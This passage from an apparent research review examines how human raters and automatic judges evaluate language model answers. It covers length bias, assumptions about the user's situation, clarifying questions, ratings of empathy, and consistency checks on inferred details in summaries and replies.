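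Raters might also choose short answers because they are easier to check. Steyvers and colleagues' results count against this, since people were about equally bad at spotting wrong answers whether the answers were very short or very long. Kabir and colleagues' programmers preferred the human answers 65% of the time, and across the full set of questions these were shorter, averaging 214 tokens against ChatGPT's 266. But the programmers also rated the human answers much higher for correctness (4.41 against 3.21 out of 5), and ten of the 12 named correctness as a reason for their choices. They recognised ChatGPT's answers 81% of the time, often by their length, so their opinion of ChatGPT may also have influenced their choices.

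### Seeming concise

People who say they like an answer because it is concise may not be referring to its length. In *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors*, Pal Chowdhury, Zhang and colleagues (2025) asked people with teaching experience to compare human tutors with an AI tutor on school maths problems, without telling them that any tutor was an AI. Five raters judged each of 210 pairs of conversations, and rated conciseness separately from empathy, engagement and how well the tutor guided the student.

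On average, the raters found the AI tutor more concise, even though its conversations had more utterances than the human tutor's in 135 cases and fewer in only 68. Raters called the shorter conversation more concise 74% of the time when it was the AI's, but only 40% of the time when it was the human's.

The mismatch comes partly from the study's design. Raters had to judge how much progress the tutor made, but they saw only the first five turns of each conversation and couldn't know its full length. Pal Chowdhury and colleagues suggest that human tutors may start slowly and speed up later.

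They also suggest that a tutor who seems engaging will seem to be making progress too. The ratings give this some support. Raters barely agreed with each other about conciseness (kappa was 0.11), and a single rater's verdicts on the four qualities agreed more than different raters' verdicts on the same quality. Raters may have called a tutor concise because they liked it. Hosking and colleagues similarly suggest that annotators who have decided an answer is bad may then assume it contains mistakes. The reasons people give for a choice, such as "it was concise", are therefore weak evidence of what caused it.

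### What the task calls for

The right length also depends on the task. In Li and colleagues' data, length was not among the three properties people valued most for creative writing, everyday tasks such as planning, or tasks such as translating and summarising. For everyday tasks, people most valued an answer that kept to the constraints in the request.

One Arena user asked for a one-day Paris itinerary with vegan meals and no museums, and chose a 102-word answer over a 346-word one. The longer answer had more chances to break the user's rules. It included a museum, and it recommended the same restaurant for lunch and for a second dinner.

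Instructions can change how raters treat length. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), OpenAI's researchers told raters to treat each summary's length as its budget. If one summary had 100 tokens and the other had 200, they were to choose whichever used its budget better. Length then had no significant effect on the quality ratings. Raters can apparently set length aside when asked to, which suggests that their preference for it isn't automatic. But the instruction also changes the question, because someone who wants to know which summary to read doesn't care how well each one used its budget.

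The device raters read on may also affect which answer they choose. A 300-word answer fills several screens on a phone and less than one on a desktop monitor. Watts and colleagues' raters all used phones, so their results can't show whether people favour long answers more on a larger screen. Giving the same pairs of answers to people on both devices would test this.

### Experts and lay raters

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, found signs that experts are less drawn to short answers than crowd workers are, even though they may need less background. They hired specialists in seven fields, including biology, law and history, who spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and explained their choices. They then compared 50 of these explanations with 50 from crowd workers in an earlier project. The experts mentioned factual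 accuracy 36 times and the crowd workers 20 times. Completeness decided the choice for 12 experts and six crowd workers, while the crowd workers were far more likely to choose an answer for being concise.

The history experts preferred human answers to GPT-3's about 76% of the time, and history was also the field where the human answers were longest relative to the model's. Economists and lawyers preferred the model's answers 90% of the time, so experts did not prefer human answers in every field.

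The two groups judged different questions and answers, and the crowd workers' explanations were optional and only about a third as long as the other group's. Xu and colleagues suggest that the groups mentioned different things because a lay reader can see whether an answer is concise but has to know the subject to see what is missing.

Raters' preference for longer or shorter answers may depend more on who the answer is for than on who judges it. Many of Xu and colleagues' questions came from a forum where people ask for simple explanations, so the experts were judging text meant for beginners. A programmer who needs a fix that afternoon might well want a shorter answer. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving specialists the same pairs of answers and asking half to choose for themselves and half for a novice. Wu and Aji showed the same pairs to experts and crowd workers, and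 the two groups agreed barely more than they would by chance (kappa = 0.08). But those experts weren't specialists in the topics, and nobody told either group who would read the answers.

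## What the answer and the rater assume about the user's situation

Raters may have to guess the user's circumstances as well as who the answer is for. The circumstances a rater imagines are called the assumed situation. "Report the fault to your landlord in writing today" will seem exactly the right advice to a rater who assumes that the tenant with the broken heating hasn't told the landlord yet, but useless to one who assumes that the tenant has already written three times. Votes don't record these assumptions, so two raters with identical standards can disagree without anyone knowing why.

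Answers also contain guesses about the user. Here, "situational interpretation" means the guesses that an answer states. It isn't a standard category, so the evidence on it comes from separate research on vague requests, assistants that remember their users, and empathy.

### Aims, circumstances and feelings

An inferred aim is a guess at what the user wants to achieve, such as "You want the heating repaired as soon as possible," when the tenant may instead want some of the rent back or to end the lease. An inferred circumstance is a guess at the facts, such as "Your landlord has been ignoring you." An inferred feeling is a guess at the user's state of mind, such as "You're probably worried about causing trouble."

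A mistake about the user's aim is usually the most harmful, because advice on repairs is no use to a tenant who wants to move out. A mistake about the circumstances may spoil only one step, for example if the answer tells the tenant to contact the council before the landlord has heard about the fault. A mistake about feelings doesn't make the advice less sound, though a tenant who is angry rather than worried may find it patronising.

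An answer can also depend on a guess without stating it. The concise answer refers the tenant to the local council's housing team, which only helps in places where councils deal with such complaints. Because the answer doesn't state this guess about where the tenant lives, the guess isn't situational interpretation, and it adds no words that would show up in a length count.

### Guessing, asking or covering several cases

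Suppose the right next step depends on whether the landlord already knows about the fault. A model can respond with a guess, such as "Your landlord has ignored you, so contact your local council's housing team," or with a question, such as "Have you told your landlord in writing yet?" It can also cover both cases: "If you haven't told your landlord, do so in writing today. If you have and nothing has happened, contact your local council's housing team."

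The guess takes 12 words, the question 8 and the two-case answer 24. The question is the shortest, but the tenant has to reply and then read a second answer, so the whole conversation may be longer. The guess is the quickest route to useful advice if it is right. Covering every case is safe, but the number of cases doubles with each further yes-or-no fact, so three unknown facts make eight cases. (Some advice will suit several of them, so the answer need not be eight times as long.)

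The interpretive answer to the tenant uses its guesses differently. Its advice doesn't depend on them, so they only add length.

Replies that ask the user a clarifying question are at a disadvantage in the usual voting format, where raters compare two single replies. The rater sees that the question hasn't solved the problem yet, but doesn't see the better answer it might have led to.

### Requests that leave things out

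An underspecified query leaves out facts that a good answer depends on. *Contextualized Evaluations* (Malaviya, Chang and colleagues, 2024) estimated how common such queries are in benchmarks. The study used GPT-4o to assign one or more types to each of 3,580 queries from five test sets, 2,500 of them from Chatbot Arena.

About 76% of the queries were open-ended, like "Can you summarize recent work on mRNAs?", and 27% were closed-ended, like a request for the capital of France. About 19% were subjective, and 18% were incomplete, which means they lacked something essential. "What is the best team in the league?" is subjective, and it is also incomplete because it doesn't name the league or the sport. Only 2% were ambiguous, with a word that had two meanings.

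Queries in the 76% may still be answerable, because an open-ended request leaves the depth and angle to the model, and many choices may be acceptable. As a stricter test, Malaviya and colleagues asked three language models whether each query needed more context, and all three answered yes for 1,881 queries (53%).

They then had the models write the missing context as follow-up questions with possible answers. For "Is coffee good for you?", one follow-up is whether the user has hypertension. Each query got about nine questions on average. Even with only two answers each, nine questions have 512 combinations of answers, so covering them all would be impractical.

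Some of the follow-up questions ask how long or detailed the answer should be, so a rater who hasn't been told what length the user wants has to guess. When 251 people checked the context for a sample of 154 queries, a majority judged 90% of the answer sets realistic and about 76% of the questions important. So perhaps a quarter of the added context concerned things that most people didn't think mattered.

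### Who gets the context

Malaviya and colleagues collected votes in three settings. In the first, neither the models nor the raters had the context, as on an ordinary leaderboard. In the second, only the raters had it. In the third, both did. In each setting, three people judged each of three pairs of models on 100 queries, for a total of 2,700 ratings. Panels of five language models judged the full set of 1,881 queries in the same way.

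The table gives each model's share of majority decisions, in percent, with ties making up the rest.

| Raters | Who had the context | GPT-4o v. Gemini 1.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet v. Llama 3.1 405B | Gemma 2 27B v. Jamba 1.5 Large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Nobody | 40–49 | 59–38 | 39–54 |
| People | Raters only | 41–51 | 46–36 | 37–50 |
| People | Raters and models | 53–33 | 56–24 | 49–34 |
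| LLM judges | Nobody | 39–53 | 47–47 | 55–39 |
| LLM judges | Judges only | 54–46 | 45–55 | 47–53 |
| LLM judges | Judges and models | 68–32 | 75–24 | 64–36 |

When both the models and the human raters had the context, GPT-4o went from losing to Gemini 1.5 Flash to beating it comfortably, and Gemma also overtook Jamba. Giving the context only to the raters reversed no pair and left the GPT-4o result almost unchanged, though Claude's lead over Llama shrank from 21 points to 9 as ties rose from 4% to 18%.

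The reversals came when the models also received the context and so wrote new answers. Those votes measure a different skill, how well a model follows about nine stated requirements. They don't show that the people who voted without context chose wrongly among the answers they saw.

The first reversal also rests on few votes, since it counts only queries with a clear majority. The percentages imply that GPT-4o won 33 queries to Gemini's 40 without context, and 48 to 30 with it. A gap of 7 in 73 queries could easily be chance, so GPT-4o may not really have been behind without context.

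For the LLM judges, by contrast, context at the judging stage was enough to put GPT-4o ahead of Gemini and Jamba ahead of Gemma. Malaviya and colleagues suggest that the LLM judges checked each requirement explicitly, which magnified small differences, while people tended to call a tie when both answers fitted the context reasonably well.

Automated judges don't always respond this much to added context. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, asked 13 judges whether requests were safe, with and without notes explaining regional terms and events. The judges kept the same verdict on over 70% of the requests, and changed it more often when the request contained words that are rare in training text. Malaviya and colleagues' context may have had more effect because it listed things to check, while these notes only explained what a request meant.

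Context also made human raters agree more. Malaviya and colleagues measured agreement as the share of votes that match the majority, so a two-to-one split counts as 67%. With the context available to everyone, agreement rose from 71% to 76% for GPT-4o and Gemini, from 66% to 75% for Claude and Llama, and from 71% to 74% for Gemma and Jamba. Only the Claude and Llama increase was statistically significant. Agreement was also weaker than these percentages suggest, because three people voting at random would average 63% if they chose each answer and a tie equally often, and 75% if they never chose a tie.

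The raters wrote reasons for their choices, and GPT-4o sorted these into surface reasons (such as style, tone, conciseness and length) and content reasons (such as correctness, completeness and relevance). Surface reasons were 5 to 7 percentage points less common when raters had the context. This fits the idea that people rely on length and style when they don't know what the user needs. But the raters who had the context also had to mark whether each answer met each requirement before they voted, and this checklist alone could have made them think more about content. The sorting also puts "length" under surface and "level of detail" under content, though raters may mean much the same thing by both.

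Malaviya and colleagues didn't test a fourth combination, in which the models have the context and the raters don't. An answer to "Is coffee good for you?" might begin, "Since you have high blood pressure". A rater who knows about the condition would see this as good tailoring, but to one who sees only the question, the condition would look made up. Whether the words count as situational interpretation therefore depends on what the user has said elsewhere.

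### What models assume by default

A model that knows nothing about the user still has to write for some kind of reader. Malaviya and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how relevant GPT-4o's ordinary answers would be to different kinds of reader. The answers suited people with a basic understanding of the topic better than experts. They also seemed to suit Western, better-off, and young or middle-aged readers best. Human ratings on 75 queries agreed moderately with Gemini's on age and culture (correlations of 0.65 and 0.53) but only weakly on income (0.28), so the income finding is the least certain. Raters who resemble the readers these answers suit may not notice that the answers depend on assumptions about the user.

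GPT-4o could adapt its answers when the prompt described the reader, but it did so better for some readers than for others. These differences were larger than usual for length, level of detail, gender and age. Malaviya and colleagues report that its answers were often too simple or too wordy for the depth requested. A rater may therefore vote for a shorter answer because only that answer met the user's stated wish.

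Many assistants now store facts about their users. This should reduce guessing, but an assistant must still guess whether a stored fact matters to the current request. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, September 2026) is a benchmark for this problem. It has 1,227 pairs of situations, built around 45 preferences. Both situations in a pair have the same stored preference and the same wording of the request, but the circumstances differ so that the preference should guide the answer in only one.

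A user who drank only hand-poured, single-origin coffee asked what to order at a market counter. When the user's wristband had plenty of credit, Claude Opus 5 recommended the pour-over, which was the right choice. When the wristband had only enough credit for coffee from the self-serve urn, the model recommended skipping the urn and getting coffee later at another shop. It had inferred that the user's aim was good coffee, but the user had asked what to order at that counter.

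Lu and colleagues tested eight recent models. When the models chose from four prepared replies, they handled both situations correctly in 24% to 66% of pairs. When they wrote their own answers, they did so in 4% to 18% of pairs, and they used the preference in both situations in 71% to 92%. The two success rates follow different scoring rules, so they can't be compared exactly. But even when a model had chosen correctly in both situations, it usually used the preference in both of its own answers.

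Relevance is part of the difficulty, because coffee preferences are obviously relevant to a question about coffee. A classifier given the preference and the request marked the preference as usable in both situations in 99.4% of pairs. A stricter prompt helped somewhat, cutting GPT-6 Astra's rate of using the preference in both situations from 71% to 54%.

An answer such as "Choose the pour-over if you have the credit, and the urn if you don't" would avoid the error by covering both cases. Lu and colleagues left out pairs where a model did this without committing to either option. That was reasonable for their purpose, since the prompt had already stated how much credit the user had, but the results therefore don't measure how much a reader would mind the longer, safer answer.

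Another language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, marked the written answers, and GPT-5.5 wrote the situations, so the exact percentages may not hold for real users. Even so, a human rater in the coffee example might praise the answer for remembering the stored preference if that was all they saw, but would mark it as a failure if they also saw the credit limit.

### Questions that readers miss

An assistant can avoid guessing by asking the user, but only if the user notices the question. In *Towards Better Health Conversations*, Sayres, Hao and colleagues (2025) watched people use health assistants built at Google. The participants brought their own health concerns, so, unlike most raters, they knew the real situation.

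In the first study, ten people with unexplained symptoms tried two versions of an assistant. One answered straight away and then asked for details, and the other asked questions for at least four turns before it answered. Eight of the ten preferred the version that asked questions first, and one said it felt more like talking to a doctor. They were willing to wait for a better answer, which a comparison of first replies would not have shown.

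In the second study, the assistant's answers were longer, and its questions came sometimes at the end and sometimes in the middle. Only one participant in ten directly answered these questions, whereas nearly everyone had in the first study. Some hadn't noticed them. Others took them as rhetorical, and one described them as "just questions for me to ask myself". Participants also reported scanning the long answers for relevant parts, while those in the first study had more often read the whole text.

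Yet when the interviewers asked about length, people tended to say that they valued the longer, more comprehensive answers, even though the length seems to have stopped many of them from giving the assistant the facts it needed. A preference vote would have recorded their approval of the length but not this problem.

Sayres and colleagues responded by changing the layout. Their final assistant, Wayfinding AI, showed its questions in the main column and its best answer so far in a second column. They compared it with unmodified Gemini 2.5 Flash in a randomised study of 130 people, who used both without knowing which was which. A specific clarifying question appeared in 88% of Wayfinding AI's first replies, compared with 8% of Gemini's.

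People found Wayfinding AI more helpful and better tailored to their situation than the other system. They had no clear preference on ease of use, efficiency, or which they would choose next time. Conversations were longer with Wayfinding AI (4.5 turns against 3.7), and the difference came from questions about what was causing symptoms (5.0 against 3.3). For other questions, such as what a vaccine is for, conversation length did not differ significantly.

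The study tested the new layout and the new questioning together, so its results don't show how much each contributed. It also measured people's opinions of the conversations, not the accuracy of the health information. But together with the interviews, it suggests that users will give the missing facts if the questions are easy to find, and that a question inside a long answer may do little except make the answer longer.

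### Statements about the user's feelings

Psychologists regard some guesses about feelings as part of empathy. Sharma, Miner and colleagues (2020) divided written empathy into three components in *A Computational Approach to Understanding Empathy Expressed in Text-Based Mental Health Support*. Emotional reactions express the writer's warmth or concern ("I feel really sad for you"). Interpretations communicate an understanding of feelings and experiences inferred from the other person's post. Explorations are questions about what the person hasn't said.

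Suppose someone posts, "I am about to have an anxiety attack." The reply "I understand how you feel" is a weak interpretation, because it claims understanding without saying what the feeling is. "This must be terrifying" is a strong one, because it names the feeling. A reply describing the responder's own anxiety attacks also counts as strong, so the category is wider than situational interpretation in that respect. But it is narrower in that it isn't designed to capture guesses about what the user wants to achieve.

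Eight trained workers labelled 10,143 pairs of posts and replies from Reddit and TalkLife, a peer support network. Their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.69, so people can recognise these components fairly reliably. The labels don't measure whether an interpretation was correct. "This must be terrifying" counts as a strong interpretation whether or not the person was terrified, which only that person could confirm.

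Sharma and colleagues then trained a model to apply the labels to 235,000 exchanges on TalkLife. Strongly empathic replies got 45% more likes from the people who had asked for support than replies with no empathy. Replies with specific questions got 44% fewer likes than replies without questions, but 47% more responses. People tend to answer a question instead of pressing "like", so an evaluation based on likes would undervalue questions. These are correlations, and longer replies may also have attracted more likes.

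Recent studies mostly find that people rate AI replies as more empathic than human ones. *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, a systematic review, found this in 13 of 15 studies, with an average advantage equivalent to about two points on a ten-point scale. The studies used only written replies, and people standing in for the patients rated the empathy.

In many of these comparisons the AI's replies may also have been longer. The best-known is a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which compared ChatGPT's and physicians' answers to patients' questions from a Reddit forum. According to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*, clinicians rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic and 4.6% of the physicians'. But ChatGPT's answers were significantly longer, as Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht (2025) point out in *Third-party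 evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*.

In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) reused 65 of those questions and had 1,454 people each read one reply while imagining they were the patient. ChatGPT's replies scored 3.25 out of 5 for empathy and the physicians' 2.60. Separate coders, who didn't know who wrote each reply, found more validation of feelings and more personal attention in ChatGPT's replies. The largest difference was in how rushed the replies seemed, with the physicians' scoring 2.42 on a three-point scale and ChatGPT's 1.11. A short reply is likely to seem rushed whatever it says, so these ratings can't separate the effect of wording from that of length.

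Ruben and colleagues also left out replies that asked for more information, because a question implies that the conversation continued. This affected only 12 of the original 195 exchanges, but it removed the main alternative to guessing about the user's situation.

In a harder test, Ovsyannikova and colleagues compared ChatGPT's replies with those of trained volunteers from a crisis line. Raters still found ChatGPT's more compassionate, by 4.08 to 3.47 on a five-point scale. In a further experiment, raters found its replies more understanding, validating and caring. The paper's main text doesn't report matching the replies for length.

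*AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that length doesn't fully explain why raters prefer model replies. People with a background in psychology and three language models wrote replies to 101 Reddit posts. The human replies averaged 234 words and GPT-4 Turbo's were just as long, while Qwen 2.5's averaged 166 and Llama 3.1's 147. Raters gave the models 4.14 to 4.20 for empathy and the people 3.71.

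Nearly all the models' replies paraphrased the post, and at least 90% validated the writer's feelings with phrases such as "It's understandable to feel passionate about something you enjoy". Only 1% to 11% contained questions. A single template, which starts with paraphrase and validation and then gives advice, fitted 83% to 90% of the models' replies and 40% of the human ones.

Some of this is not situational interpretation, because an accurate paraphrase adds nothing to what the user wrote, and validating a feeling the user has described involves no guess. The models' replies also differed from the human ones in many other ways, including the advice they gave. So although Gueorguieva and colleagues' results rule out extra length as the reason for the models' advantage in their study, they don't show how much of that advantage came from inferred feelings.

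The padded and interpretive answers to the tenant would make a closer comparison, since both have 66 words and give the same advice. If raters preferred the interpretive one, neither length nor advice could be the reason. The result might still depend on who was rating, because the tenant knows whether the landlord has been ignoring them, while a third party can only judge whether that sounds plausible and may imagine a situation in which it is true.

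AI replies also appeal to the people who receive them, not only to third parties. In *Empathy on Demand* (2026), a study of support in response to verbal harassment, recipients felt more heard after an AI's reply than after a human expert's, by 0.82 standard deviations. They also felt better able to cope. A reply can evidently make people feel understood without coming from someone who knows them, but that feeling doesn't show that every guess in the reply was right.

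## Added interpretation and judgements of consistency

A guess that makes someone feel understood may count as an error when a rater checks for consistency. For example, a tenant might be pleased to read "Your landlord has been ignoring you", but whether that statement is consistent depends on what the rater compares it with.

### Four kinds of consistency

A rater can compare an answer with a source text, a persona, the earlier conversation or a reference answer. Suppose a council has told the model to play a sympathetic adviser and to rely on a leaflet about repairs. The tenant has already said that two emails to the landlord got no reply. The model gives the concise answer and adds, "Your landlord has been ignoring you."

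| Compared with | Verdict on the added sentence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The leaflet (source text) | Fails | The leaflet contains nothing about this landlord |
| The sympathetic adviser (persona) | Passes | The sentence takes the tenant's side |
| The earlier conversation | Passes, more or less | Two emails went unanswered, though the landlord may not have seen them |
| The concise answer (reference answer) | Loses marks | The reference makes no such claim |

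If the tenant had instead written that the landlord was sending an engineer on Friday, the sentence would contradict the conversation, and the other three verdicts would stay the same.

None of these comparisons tests whether a statement is true. *FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a passage that says water has a smell. A summary that calls water odourless is correct but inconsistent with the passage.

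Benchmarks of summaries commonly count a whole summary as inconsistent if any part of it is, so longer summaries are more likely to fail. If each sentence independently has a 5% chance of containing an unsupported detail, a three-sentence summary fails 14% of the time and a ten-sentence one 40%. The sentences are equally reliable in both, so a per-sentence rate would show no difference.

### "Their son Johnny"

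In *Analyzing LLM Behavior in Dialogue Summarization*, Ferracane, Lipton and Ramprasad (2024) gave the name "circumstantial inference" to one kind of added interpretation, a plausible statement that the context suggests but does not state. In a conversation from their study, Greg asks Betsy to pick up Johnny from kindergarten, but she can't, and points out that it is his turn on Tuesdays. GPT-4's summary calls Johnny "their son". Neither speaker says so, but two people who take turns collecting a child from kindergarten are probably his parents.

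They defend such inferences with the philosopher Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, which holds that cooperative speakers say enough and no more. Greg and Betsy both know who Johnny is, so Betsy would learn nothing new from "our son Johnny". If Johnny is their son, we should therefore expect neither of them to mention it, and their silence isn't evidence against the summary. Someone who reads only the summary doesn't share their knowledge and may find the extra words useful.

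The maxim explains why speakers leave out what they both know, but we can't infer from it what they left out. Greg and Betsy would also leave out their relationship to Johnny if he were their nephew. A second example from Ferracane and colleagues is weaker. Peyton has been asking for a video game, and Cameron replies, "Honey, I am not having enough time to come home." The summary calls Peyton their daughter, but "honey" doesn't establish that, since Greg also calls Betsy "honey" and she isn't his daughter.

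Ferracane and colleagues accept that the same kind of inference can matter much more in other settings. If a doctor and a patient discuss blood sugar, a summary might state that the patient has diabetes. Grice's argument applies here too, since two people who both know about a diagnosis may not name it. The inference might be as probable as the one about Johnny, but a mistake would do more harm. If the summary goes into a medical record, the next doctor can't tell whether someone diagnosed diabetes or the model guessed it, and may prescribe drugs for it.

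To find out how common these inferences are, Ferracane and colleagues hired two fact-checkers with a background in linguistics to mark every part of a summary that misrepresented the dialogue or was not supported by it. Their agreement was 66.94% in pairwise F1, which is twice the number of shared marks divided by the total number of marks both people made. For example, if one person marks ten passages, the other marks eight, and six of the passages are the same, F1 is 12/18, or 67%.

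The instructions may have caused some of the disagreement. They allowed new information that was "common knowledge" or "a logical inference", but not information that relied on "external facts or deductions". Annotators could have put "their son" in either category.

About 23% of GPT-4's summaries contained at least one inconsistency. Circumstantial inferences made up roughly 38% of the errors by GPT-4 and a smaller model, Alpaca-13B, taken together, compared with 1% for BART, an older model trained specifically to summarise. The newer models were evidently adding more guesses. Logical errors fell from over half of the total to 17%, which would raise the share of other errors, but not enough to explain a jump from 1% to 38%. One author sorted the errors into categories alone, so there is no agreement figure for the 38%. GPT-4 and Alpaca date from 2023, and current models may behave differently.

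Automatic detectors had trouble with these summaries. Ferracane and colleagues scored the detectors by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of inconsistent summaries a detector catches and the share of consistent ones it passes, so guessing gives 50%. Four older detectors, which ask questions about the text or test whether the source implies the summary, scored between 40% and 50% on the newer models' summaries. The worst one would have scored 60% with every verdict reversed, so the cut-off for its scores may have been badly set. ChatGPT, asked directly whether each summary was consistent, scored 73% on the older models' summaries but only 60% on the newer ones.

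The best method gave ChatGPT a separate prompt for each type of error, including one that defined circumstantial inference. Another prompt then rated how well the source supported each suspect passage, and fully supported passages were dropped. The method scored 76% on the older models' summaries and 70% on the newer ones, and it was noticeably better at catching circumstantial inferences. It was still poor at finding the exact words at fault, with an F1 against the human marks of 33% on the newer models' summaries, about half of what the two fact-checkers achieved with each other.

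### Harmless and disputed additions

A rater who can only answer "consistent" or "inconsistent" has to treat an addition like "their son" the same as an invented diagnosis. Bao and colleagues added two labels between these, "benign" and "questionable". An addition is benign if it clearly goes beyond the source but is supported by world knowledge, common sense or logic, so that a reader would accept or welcome it. It is questionable if people may reasonably disagree about whether it goes beyond the source, and all other additions are labelled "unwanted".

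Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in detecting such errors, applied the labels to summaries from ten models. Eight of the models changed rank depending on which labels counted as errors. The table gives the percentage of summaries from four of the models that had at least one error.

| Model | Unwanted only | Plus questionable | Plus benign |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39 | 52 | 66 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 44 | 54 | 62 |
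| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 | 62 | 84 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 64 | 74 | 79 |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did much better than Phi-3 Mini, a small model, when only unwanted additions counted as faults, and slightly worse when all additions did. For 21% of Claude's summaries, the only fault was a benign addition. A reader who wants helpful background would therefore rank the two models differently from a reader who wants only what is in the source. With only about 60 summaries per model, small gaps in the table could be due to chance.

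The annotators found the borderline cases hard. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.75 for the clear labels and 0.58 when questionable additions formed a separate category. These figures include a second round in which annotators discussed their disagreements. In the first round, when they worked alone, agreement was sometimes as low as zero.

All these summaries were hard cases, because Bao and colleagues chose passages on which popular detectors disagreed, so the error rates are higher than they would be for ordinary summaries. This also put those detectors at a disadvantage, since whenever they disagree at least one must be wrong. But detectors that were not used to choose the passages did little better, and the best of them, GPT-4 Turbo, had a balanced accuracy of 58%. A later method, FaithJudge, reached 72% on the same benchmark with a small model as the judge, according to *Benchmarking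 LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025).

Other projects have tried to settle disputes with more detailed rules. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* (2026), a benchmark of image descriptions, lets a model call a street Parisian if the Eiffel Tower is in the background, but annotators must mark "This is a beach in Thailand" as an error if the beach could be anywhere tropical. The test is whether the evidence singles out the claim. Under that test, "their son" would probably be acceptable, but Cameron's "daughter" probably wouldn't.

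The projects treat expressions of doubt differently. *Can Humans Dream of Electric Sheep?* has annotators ignore phrases such as "it may be" and judge the claim underneath. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), which covers summaries, has them check whether doubt is preserved. For example, if a document attributes a claim to an anonymous source, a summary that leaves out the uncertainty counts as unsupported. The interpretive answer to the tenant says "it sounds as if your landlord has been ignoring you". Annotators who ignore "it sounds as if" would mark this as unsupported, but others might accept it as an honest guess.

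Splitting a claim into parts can show which parts the evidence supports. *FECT* (2025), a study of claims about customer-service calls, divides "Customer was annoyed about slow delivery" into four: there was a delivery, it was slow, the customer was annoyed, and the slow delivery was what annoyed them. A transcript might support the first three but not the last. "Your landlord has been ignoring you" similarly implies that the landlord knows about the fault, hasn't acted and is choosing not to. A tenant who reports sending two emails without a reply has given some evidence for the first two parts and very little for the third.

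Even experts may disagree about which departures from a source matter. In an example from *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025), three annotators checked a summary of a patient's record. One flagged that the summary left out a gastric bypass operation, while the other two focused on wrong dates for hospital and doctor's visits.

The human labels in established benchmarks may also be wrong. In *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?*, Atasoy, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check summaries from two such benchmarks. Two adjudicators then reviewed 141 cases where the two models and the original label didn't all agree. Both models disagreed with the label in 84 of these cases, and the adjudicators sided with the models in 70 of those 84.

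The 70 decisions in the models' favour don't show that the models were right each time. The adjudicators were two of the paper's authors, and they saw the models' reasons but only a bare label from the original annotators. They were also much more willing to add an error than to remove one. When both models found an error in a summary labelled "consistent", the adjudicators agreed in 43 of 44 cases. When both models found no error in a summary labelled "inconsistent", they agreed in 27 of 40. After reading why a detail lacks support, a person may find it hard to see that detail as harmless again.

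### Matching a reply that a person wrote

Comparing an answer with a reference answer penalises additions whether or not they are justified. UPHELD, a benchmark from the freelance marketplace Upwork, is a conversational example. In *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to write conversations in which an assistant helps with everyday tasks, such as cancelling a subscription or following a recipe. They cut each conversation off at various points and had language models write the next turn.

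Annotators saw the conversation so far, the script writer's next turn (option A) and a model's (option B), but not who had written which. Five people rated each of about 30,700 replies on three scales:

| Scale | Possible scores | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Content | 1 to 5 | Do the two options convey the same information? |
| Style | 1, 3 or 5 | Could the same person have written both? |
| Reasonableness | 1 or 5 | Is option B a reasonable way to continue, whatever option A says? |

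If option B contained everything in option A plus further relevant details, the instructions allowed annotators to give it a content score of at most 3. Annotators could also mark a reply as unreasonable for being "excessively wordy". A difference in length alone was not supposed to affect the style score.

In one of the paper's examples, a user's printer won't print. The assistant has suggested checking whether it is the default printer, and the user asks how. The script writer's reply names the menu to open on Windows and on a Mac. The model's reply names the same menus, explains what mark to look for and how to change the setting, and then starts to suggest restarting the printer. An annotator gave the model's reply 3 for content, 1 for style and 5 for reasonableness.

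The 3 was the highest content score the rules allowed. But the user had asked how to check, and only the model's reply explained what to look for. By the usual meaning of thoroughness, the model gave the better answer, and voters might well have preferred it.

In the other example, someone is shopping for a car and the assistant has asked what size they want. The script writer recommends a popular truck, the Ford F-150, and asks whether the buyer has test-driven one. The model's answer describes trucks as good for hauling and towing, then lists six questions about use, passengers, fuel, budget, brand and features. An annotator gave this answer the lowest score on all three scales.

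Six questions at once may be too many for a chat. But in the conversation as printed, the buyer never mentions trucks, so the buyer's last message may be missing. If the annotator didn't see that message either, the model's reply may have seemed unreasonable because it assumed the buyer wanted a truck. The script writer's reply makes the same assumption, but annotators rated only the model's for reasonableness.

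A third conversation shows how noisy single ratings can be. A user stuck on internships writes, "Can't decide." The script writer asks what the user is deciding between. The model says that having several options is "a great problem to have", then asks for the options and their pros and cons. An annotator gave the content a score of 1, meaning no overlap, even though both replies ask for the options. Both also assume that the user has several offers, when the user might be unsure whether to do an internship at all. Across the dataset, agreement between annotators had an average kappa of 0.33.

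Every model's replies were mostly reasonable, with average scores above 80% of the maximum, but they often differed from the script writer's in content and style. GPT-4o scored lower than the older GPT-3.5. Subasic and colleagues re-examined 60 turns where the two models' scores differed and found GPT-4o wordier and less engaging. A low score therefore partly reflects how much longer a reply is than the short line in the script.

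A conversation can also continue in many good ways, so relying on a single reference reply is questionable. Subasic and colleagues answer that their conversations are about definite tasks. They had GPT-4o write two replies to each of 100 UPHELD turns and judge whether the content was similar. It judged the two replies similar in 93% of cases, compared with 74% for open-ended questions. But this only shows that GPT-4o tends to repeat itself, which it could do even if its replies always differed from a script writer's.

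Subasic and colleagues then checked how well automatic scores predicted the human ones. In this selection of their results, 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect relationship.

| Automatic score | Content | Style | Reasonableness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity of meaning (embeddings) | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 |
| Word overlap (ROUGE-1) | 0.34 | 0.32 | 0.12 |
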